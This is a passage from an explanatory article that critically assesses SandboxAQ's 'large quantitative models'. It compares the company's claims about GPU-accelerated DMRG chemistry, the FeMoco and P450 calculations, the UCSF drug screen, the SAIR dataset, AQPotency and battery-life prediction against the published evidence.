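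Computing time rises so steeply that an 80-fold speedup allows a D only about four times larger, or about three times as many orbitals, though this is still a useful gain.

The paper's chemistry results are more limited. It gives timings but no energy for FeMoco. For P450, it gives the energies of three spin states, the lowest two of which are almost equal. Menczer and colleagues caution that ordering the states reliably will require larger active spaces and a treatment of the electrons left out. In its July press release, SandboxAQ (2024) suggested that the method could help predict toxicity and "de-risk clinical trials", but the P450 calculation didn't include a drug, so the results are far from demonstrating either.

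The choice of orbitals can matter more than the precision of DMRG. In *Orbital Optimization of Large Active Spaces via AI-Accelerators*, Legeza, Menczer and colleagues (2025) alternated between a DMRG calculation and a step that reshapes the orbitals to lower the energy. For heptacene, a molecule of seven carbon rings in a row, the reshaping lowered the energy by about 125 kilocalories per mole at every bond dimension they tried, whereas chemical accuracy is 1 kilocalorie per mole. Their largest case, a row of 20 rings with 82 electrons in 82 orbitals, took about a day. For a single iron atom surrounded by sulphur, the smallest active space never gave a stable answer, because it left out a set of iron orbitals that mattered. A faster chip helps here mainly by letting chemists include more orbitals, so they have to guess less about which ones matter.

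NVIDIA designed its newer Blackwell chips mainly for low-precision arithmetic because training a neural network tolerates rounding errors, but quantum chemistry usually needs about 16 significant digits. In *Mixed-precision ab initio tensor network state methods adapted for NVIDIA Blackwell technology*, Brower, Rodriguez Bernabeu and colleagues (2025) got around this by splitting each number into 8-bit slices, multiplying the slices separately and adding the results. With six slices, the energies almost exactly matched those from ordinary high-precision arithmetic. With two, the program sometimes returned energies below the true minimum, which is physically impossible.

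PNNL's *AI Accelerators Deliver Accurate Models for Challenging Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2026), the April announcement of this study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, credits the team with having "solved" FeMoco and P450 to chemical accuracy. That goes too far. The error in a DMRG energy has several parts:

total error = rounding + limited D + missing orbitals and electrons + errors in the assumed structure

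Brower and colleagues tested the first part. They compared their energies for fluorine and nitrogen molecules with exact or nearly exact answers for the same limited set of orbitals, and their energies for P450 and FeMoco with results from their own DMRG program running in ordinary precision. None of these comparisons used experimental data. The study shows that DMRG can run on chips built for AI without losing accuracy, which matters if chipmakers keep favouring low precision. It doesn't yet show a gain in speed for the hardest cases, where the Blackwell server was 10 to 15% slower than the H100 server.

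### How Chan's group solved the FeMoco model

FeMoco became famous in quantum computing in 2017, when researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed it as a problem worth building a quantum computer for. They used a 54-orbital model. Garnet Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, recalls in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* that a laptop could solve it in a few hours, because the model lacked the unpaired electrons that make FeMoco difficult. His group published the harder 76-orbital model in 2019.

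In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues also solved the FeMoco model on conventional processors, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They suspected that FeMoco's lowest-energy state was fairly simple but hard to find among many similar ones. Each iron atom behaves like a small magnet that can point up or down, which gives 35 relevant arrangements. Combining these with the ways of distributing the charge and the extra electrons gave 78,750 starting configurations.

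The group put all of these through a crude, fast calculation and kept the best 24 for each arrangement, 840 in all. They ranked those with coupled cluster theory, which starts from a simple configuration and adds corrections for two, three, four or more electrons moving together. Only three candidates reached the most computationally intensive calculations. For two of them, the coupled cluster and DMRG estimates of the energy agreed closely, and the group put the uncertainty at about 1.25 kilocalories per mole. An earlier DMRG calculation on the same model had been off by about 63 kilocalories per mole.

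More computing power alone would not have been enough. Even at D = 18,000, the DMRG energy was almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the group's estimate of the exact answer, so they had to extrapolate. Zhai and colleagues calculate that closing the gap directly would need a D of about 393,000 and 4 billion processor-core hours. That is roughly 1,500 times the core hours they used for DMRG, too many for an 80-fold faster server to make up. Starting from the right configurations, and allowing spin-up and spin-down electrons to have different orbitals, made the extrapolation short enough to trust.

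The remaining doubt is about the extrapolation. On Fe₄S₄, a smaller iron-sulphur cluster, the SandboxAQ and NVIDIA collaboration obtained a slightly lower, and therefore better, DMRG energy than Chan's group, at a smaller D. The two groups' extrapolated values differ by about 1.1 kilocalories per mole, so an uncertainty of 1.25 for the much harder FeMoco may be a little too small. *Automated generation and execution of large-scale semidefinite programs* (2026) uses a method that gives a lower limit on FeMoco's energy. The calculation took about 25 hours on one H100 GPU, but the limit is some 400 kilocalories per mole below the DMRG estimate, too far to resolve the doubt.

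Chan's result strongly supports SandboxAQ's decision not to wait, since FeMoco was the molecule people most often cited as a reason to build a quantum computer. It gives weaker support to the idea that AI chips are the answer. Chan would welcome quantum computers, but writes that he is "just not waiting for them to be built first". Given a good starting guess, quantum computers give answers with a known error, which extrapolation can't do, and a rough guess may be enough.

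Other researchers think the result is less conclusive. James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, told Quanta Magazine (*Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required*) that 20 years of work on one system may not transfer to others. Chan's best answer is that similar methods have worked on iron-sulphur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. Whitfield expects quantum computers to show their advantage in simulating how a system changes over time. Daniel Suess, who studies nitrogenase at MIT, pointed out that the calculation describes only the enzyme's resting state, while making ammonia takes a series of further states.

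### From a few accurate energies to a training set

Whitfield's question about transfer matters even more for LQMs, because a network needs examples from many different systems. DMRG produces them slowly. Legeza and colleagues needed 12.6 hours on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, or about 100 GPU hours, to calculate their most accurate Fe₄S₄ energy. The computing time used for AQCat's 13.5 million training calculations would produce about 4,000 such energies. Many molecules need far less time, and some of the 2025 calculations took only minutes. But chemists need DMRG most for clusters like Fe₄S₄, where faster methods are least reliable.

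DMRG energies can also be inconsistent because they depend on the active space, which chemists still choose largely by intuition, as Menczer and colleagues acknowledge. The best choice of orbitals can change as atoms move during a reaction. A network trained on such data would learn the effects of those choices along with the chemistry.

A small number of accurate energies can still be valuable. Chemists can use a few dozen to find out which DFT approximation to trust for a family of materials. They can also train a network on plentiful DFT data first and then retrain it on a smaller, better set, so that it has to learn only a correction:

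E(accurate) ≈ E(DFT) + Δ

Justin Smith and colleagues did this for small organic molecules in 2019, using about 5 million DFT calculations and then about 500,000 coupled cluster calculations. Even the smaller set was more than 100 times larger than 4,000.

SandboxAQ has said it already makes this link. Its July 2024 press release states that its researchers use the DMRG results "to train AI networks" and that the accompanying paper outlines this, but the paper describes no such training. SandboxAQ does not appear to have published an LQM trained on DMRG results since then. Zhai and colleagues also mention machine learning only as a future step.

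A quantum computer would not fix the shortage by itself. Zhai and colleagues cite a recent estimate that one would need 8.6 hours to calculate a single FeMoco energy, so each machine would produce fewer than three training examples a day. A less computationally demanding classical method looks more promising. In the FeMoco study, one such method, a form of coupled cluster theory, identified the right families of low-energy states, although its ordering of them was uncertain by about 5 kilocalories per mole. If that holds for other metal clusters, SandboxAQ could generate most of its training data that way and reserve DMRG for checking the difficult cases.

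## What the models have achieved and how outsiders judge them

SandboxAQ's most cited result comes from drug discovery. Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. His institute at the University of California, San Francisco, used the company's software to look for compounds that might treat Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

### The search at UCSF

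Published accounts of the search differ. In his 2024 techUK article, Hidary said LQMs had raised the hit rate in Alzheimer's research 50 to 100 times. ITPro later reported 5.5 million compounds screened in a month, with a hit rate 30 times higher. The most detailed account is a marketing case study, SandboxAQ's *How UCSF Transformed Neurodegenerative Drug Development with Quantitative AI*. It gives these figures, apart from the number of hits, which follows from the others:

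| | Conventional screen | With SandboxAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds considered | 250,000 | 5.6 million |
| Compounds tested in the laboratory | 250,000 | 7,000 |
| Hit rate | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Hits | about 25 | about 24 |
| Time | 1 year | 1 month |

The two screens found about the same number of hits, but the new approach required the laboratory to test only 7,000 compounds instead of 250,000, which is a worthwhile gain. SandboxAQ calls the new approach "36x cheaper", but that figure is just 250,000 divided by 7,000, so it leaves out the cost of the computing.

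A ratio of hit rates is unreliable when it is based on few hits. Suppose a laboratory with a usual hit rate of 0.1% tests 1,000 compounds and finds one hit, about what it should expect. If software then picks another 1,000 compounds and 30 are active, the ratio is 30, but the first screen could easily have produced no hits or three. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to more than 1,000.

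The UCSF figures are much firmer than that. With about 25 hits on each side, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19 to 60 for the improvement factor. Rounding adds some uncertainty, because a baseline reported as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. A factor of 30 is consistent with these figures. Hidary's factor of 100 is very unlikely, though he may have meant a different screen.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell what counted as a hit. The case study describes a phenotype screen, in which researchers look for a change in cells and needn't know which protein a compound acts on. Hidary's article defined hits as interactions between compounds and their biological targets, which is a different measurement. The case study also doesn't give the dose or size of effect required for a hit. A compound that works only at 10 micromolar is a thousand times less potent than one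 that works at 10 nanomolar, so the ratio means very little if the two screens had different cut-offs. SandboxAQ and UCSF do not appear to have published a paper with these details.

The comparison is also easy to win, because the conventional screen tested its whole library and almost any sensible way of choosing compounds should beat that. A harder test would use a standard docking program, which quickly fits molecules into a protein's pocket, to choose 7,000 compounds from the same 5.6 million. According to the case study, Prusiner had tried other computational platforms without success, but the case study includes no results for them.

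It isn't clear how much a trained model contributed to the UCSF result. When SandboxAQ (2023) first announced the work, it said the method was a physics simulation, a version of free energy perturbation that estimates how strongly one molecule binds instead of comparing two. In the same announcement, the president of another customer, Riboscience, said the software could handle more than 20,000 molecules a day. At that rate, the library of 5.6 million would take about 280 days, so a faster method presumably ruled out most of it first. If the simulation did the final ranking, the UCSF result is good evidence for using equations in drug discovery, but weaker evidence for networks trained on their output.

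### From a hit to a medicine

Most hits never become drugs. Chemists first repeat the test at several doses and check that the compound isn't just poisoning the cells or interfering with the measurement. After a phenotype screen, they usually try to identify the protein it acts on. They then make many variants, looking for one that is potent, dissolves, isn't broken down too quickly by the liver and, for a brain disease, enters the brain from the blood. If that variant seems safe in animals, Phase 1 trials test its safety in a few people, Phase 2 trials look for a benefit and the right dose, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

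Developing a drug typically takes more than a decade and costs over $2 billion, and 90% of candidates fail in clinical trials, according to Fortune (2026). Cutting a screen from a year to a month saves less than a tenth of that time. The failure rate will fall only if the software also finds better compounds, and the UCSF hit rate can't show whether it does.

Hidary (2025) wrote in *Large quantitative models* that in 2024 Prusiner's team did not expect a promising Parkinson's therapy to reach clinical trials until 2031. He said the research was now moving faster but gave no new date. UCSF School of Medicine's *Leadership Transition in the UCSF Institute for Neurodegenerative Diseases* (2026) announced that Prusiner would step down as director in June to focus on research, particularly Parkinson's therapies. It mentioned "significant progress" but no drug in trials.

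Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has stronger evidence behind it. Insilico Medicine, which doesn't call its software an LQM, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so the effect could shrink or disappear in a larger trial. Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

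Insilico's software ranked possible targets partly on evidence from scientific papers, so text helped to find one of the most advanced AI-discovered drugs. This counts against Hidary's claim that the answers aren't in existing text, although no paper contained the molecule itself. SandboxAQ does not appear to have a compound in human trials yet, and its drug results so far are about finding candidates. Insilico took about seven years to reach Phase 3, so it would be unfair to expect SandboxAQ to have a compound at that stage already.

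### SAIR and AQPotency

Outsiders can examine SAIR, SandboxAQ's open dataset for drug discovery, much more closely than the UCSF screen. Lemos, Beckwith and colleagues (2025), in *SAIR*, started from laboratory measurements in two public databases, ChEMBL and BindingDB. The measurement is the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity. Chemists usually put it on a logarithmic scale:

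pIC50 = −log₁₀(IC50 in moles per litre)

A compound with an IC50 of 1 micromolar scores 6, and one with an IC50 of 10 nanomolar scores 8. For most of these compounds, nobody has determined how the molecule sits in the protein, so the team used an AI model called Boltz-1x to predict it. They generated five structures for each of 1,048,857 protein-molecule pairs, about 5.2 million in all.

About 97% of the structures passed PoseBusters, a set of automatic checks for faults such as impossible bond lengths and badly strained shapes. A structure that passes is physically possible, but the molecule may still be in the wrong place. Lemos and colleagues then tested whether existing programs could predict the measured potencies from the structures. None did well, though a neural network called AEV-PLIG did best and two traditional scoring formulas did worst. The predictions tracked potency about as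 closely as the confidence scores Boltz-1x gave its structures, which were not designed to predict potency.

The neural networks had learned from experimental structures, so retraining them on SAIR would probably help. Laboratories also measure IC50 in different ways, and the dataset mixes their results, which limits how well any model can do. At the launch, SandboxAQ said models using SAIR could make predictions at least 1,000 times faster than physics-based methods, according to insideHPC's *SandboxAQ Announces ‘SAIR’ Open Dataset for Drug Discovery* (2025). That may well be true, but the benchmark suggests accuracy is harder to achieve than speed.

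SAIR doesn't fit Hidary's definition of LQM data. Its potencies come from laboratories. Its structures are synthetic, but they come from a model trained mainly on experimental structures, not from solving the equations of physics.

Two outside groups have found the structures useful. In *MOLRGEN*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026) used SAIR because it covers proteins with no known experimental structure. They located each protein's binding pocket from the predicted position of the molecule, added structures from another dataset, SIU, and removed those that their preparation software couldn't handle. That left 4,500 proteins with one structure each, from a dataset of 5.2 million structures. In one of the first outside uses of SandboxAQ's data, they used these to test and train language models that design molecules, rewarding designs that a docking program scored well.

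The other group, Yatsenko and Thiagarajan (2026), works at Tessel Biosciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Sesame* describes the model they trained on SAIR and ZINC, a large public library of molecules. Given a protein pocket and a fragment that a chemist wants to keep, the model builds the rest of the molecule. Both groups mainly used SAIR's predicted structures, and neither checked its potencies against new experiments.

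AQPotency, which SandboxAQ released on 19 August 2026, doesn't need a structure. A chemist enters a protein's catalogue number and a molecule written as a string of characters, and the model returns a predicted pIC50 with an estimate of its uncertainty. It runs on ordinary processors, at about 2,000 protein-molecule pairs in 15 seconds according to SandboxAQ's product page, and costs as little as $1 per 1,000 pairs. At those rates, screening all 5.6 million compounds in the UCSF search would take about 12 hours and cost $5,600.

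In its documentation, SandboxAQ sensibly recommends AQPotency for ranking compounds, not for predicting exact potencies, and advises chemists to follow it with slower, more accurate physics-based methods. The model can't determine which pocket a molecule binds to or how the molecule acts, according to SandboxAQ's *How AQPotency Ranks Compounds Swiftly, Without a Crystal Structure*. Its output does show whether the protein was in its training data and how closely the molecule resembles those it was trained on, which is an improvement on models that return only a number for anything a chemist enters.

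SandboxAQ (2026) gave prices but no accuracy figures in its launch announcement for AQPotency, although Andrea Bortolato, its vice-president of drug discovery, said the model had worked in eight customer programmes "with experimentally validated impact". A convincing benchmark would test AQPotency on proteins and chemical families left out of its training data. Otherwise, a model can score well by reproducing the tendency of certain kinds of molecule to bind certain proteins. AQPotency predicts a laboratory measurement, so it was almost certainly trained on such measurements and is probably an LQM only in the looser senses of the term.

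A product from June is closer to Hidary's definition of a large quantitative model. According to Drug Discovery Online (2026), it uses a physics simulation to predict whether a compound that binds to a receptor will switch the receptor on or block it.

### Predicting how long a battery will last

NOVONIX makes equipment that measures the charge going into and out of a battery so precisely that tiny losses show up early. In October 2024, SandboxAQ announced that LQMs trained on these measurements had cut the time needed to predict a battery's life by 95% and were 35 times more accurate than traditional models. After 40 high-precision charging cycles, their predictions were off by an average of 11 cycles.

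The two companies' technical paper that month reported larger errors. Sours, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Early-Cycle Current Pulses Enable ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers*, bought 57 commercial cells from three manufacturers and ran them at different temperatures and voltages. They used short pulses of current during the first 102 cycles instead of the high-precision measurements. Each pulse makes the voltage drop, which gives the cell's internal resistance:

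R = ΔV / I

Resistance tends to rise as a cell ages. The team trained the model on cells from two manufacturers and tested it on cells from the third. The cells lasted between 700 and 2,400 cycles. The model predicted when a cell would fall to 90%, 85% and 80% of its original capacity, with average errors of 105, 160 and 230 cycles. Adding the pulse data cut the error by more than half at the 85% and 80% thresholds. The best model was a weighted sum of at most 20 measured features, so if it counts as a large quantitative model, "large" must refer to something other than the model's size.

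The paper used different measurements, so it can't confirm the 11-cycle figure. SandboxAQ's *The Secret to Slashing Battery Test Times* (2025), written by scientists from both companies, is a closer check. Their high-precision test took about four weeks, while running the same types of cell to the end of the experiment took up to two years. That is about 96% less time, so the claim about time is fair if the alternative is waiting for the battery to wear out.

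The accuracy claim is less secure. Predictions from six high-precision cycles had an average error of 46 cycles on types of cell left out of training. Predictions from 25 cycles, on a more varied set of over 4,000 cells, had an average error of 108. These are good results, but the errors are about four and ten times the best result of 11 cycles. The 35-fold improvement probably compares that best result with the error Sours and colleagues found for older methods, which was roughly 385 cycles, or 35 times 11. Against the same baseline, an error of 46 would be about an eightfold improvement.

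Other researchers had also found ways to predict battery life without long tests. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) traces the use of high-precision measurements to a late-2009 paper by a team at Dalhousie University in Canada, where NOVONIX's founders trained. In 2019 a model from researchers at institutions including Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute predicted battery life to within 9%, according to Stanford University (2019). TechSpot reports that a more recent University of Michigan model needs 50 cycles and reduces testing by up to 95%. SandboxAQ and NOVONIX's contribution is therefore mainly a set of measurements that work across manufacturers. SandboxAQ is still developing battery models that start from atomic simulations, according to its *Building Better Batteries with LQMs*.

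### Investors, customers and critics

ITPro put SandboxAQ's funding at $800 million and its valuation at $5.3 billion at the end of 2024, and mHealthSpot's *SandboxAQ brings physics-based AI drug discovery to Claude chatbot* later put the total raised at over $950 million. The money pays for computing and scientists. It shows that people who could look at the company's finances expected a return, but not that the models are accurate. SandboxAQ also sells cybersecurity and navigation products, and investors may be betting on those. The valuation may also overstate the company's worth, because a private company's valuation is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by all its shares, and the newest shares often carry protections that the others lack.

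Some of SandboxAQ's biggest backers also have other business with it. NVIDIA, an investor, makes the chips that SandboxAQ uses and helped write the papers on running quantum chemistry on those chips. Google is also an investor, and in June 2026 its cloud division agreed to offer SandboxAQ's models alongside its own language model, Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science*, called the deal "an admission that, for science, a different kind of model is needed". That reads too much into the deal, because cloud marketplaces sell all sorts of software and Google wants researchers to use SandboxAQ's models together with Gemini.

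Partners and customers are just as positive, mostly in SandboxAQ's own announcements. Sanofi's chief executive, Paul Hudson, said in 2023 only that he looked forward to seeing how the technology could help. Prusiner's praise carries more weight because his institute used the software. So does that of Dario Alessi of the University of Dundee, who says SandboxAQ's models have improved the "activity and selectivity" of compounds for Parkinson's. But Alessi isn't disinterested, because he leads the Michael J. Fox Foundation programme through which SandboxAQ has a $25 million research grant (SandboxAQ, 2024). Gary Miller of Columbia University credits the collaboration with finding molecules that bind selectively to SV2C, a difficult protein linked to Parkinson's. A paper with the binding data would let others check this specific claim.

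Axios (2025) reported that MapLight Therapeutics would pay SandboxAQ up to $200 million to discover and develop drugs for disorders of the central nervous system. The total includes an upfront payment, and the rest depends on preclinical, development, regulatory and commercial milestones, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *SandboxAQ Enters into Collaboration with MapLight Therapeutics to Develop CNS Therapies* (2025). MapLight therefore has a good reason to check SandboxAQ's results. Most such programmes fail before the later milestones, so SandboxAQ will probably receive much less than $200 million.

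No outside scientist appears to have published a detailed critique of the term LQM, of SandboxAQ's benchmarks or of the "quantum" in its branding. The closest thing in the press is the phrase "so-called large quantitative models", which slightly distances a Bloomberg story from the term; Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *Google Cloud to Offer Specialist AI Models for Science Research* (2026). LQMs run on ordinary chips, so doubts about when quantum computers will be useful, such as Jensen Huang's in 2025, are not criticisms of LQMs.

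The silence is weak evidence for or against the models. Chemists who build similar models call them interatomic potentials or affinity models, so they have little reason to argue about SandboxAQ's label. They also can't properly criticise the UCSF screen without its data. The most useful criticism so far comes from SandboxAQ's own scientists, who reported that existing methods did poorly on SAIR and that the battery model may fail under conditions absent from its training data.

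SandboxAQ's best reply to sceptics is its published work. SandboxAQ (2026) announced in June that its research on magnetic catalysts had passed peer review at npj Computational Materials, and a version of the *SAIR* (2026) paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. With the OpenFold consortium, the company has also released a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, along with its training code, according to SandboxAQ's *AQAffinity*. Outsiders can test all of this themselves, but they can't yet test the UCSF hit rate or the 11-cycle battery prediction.
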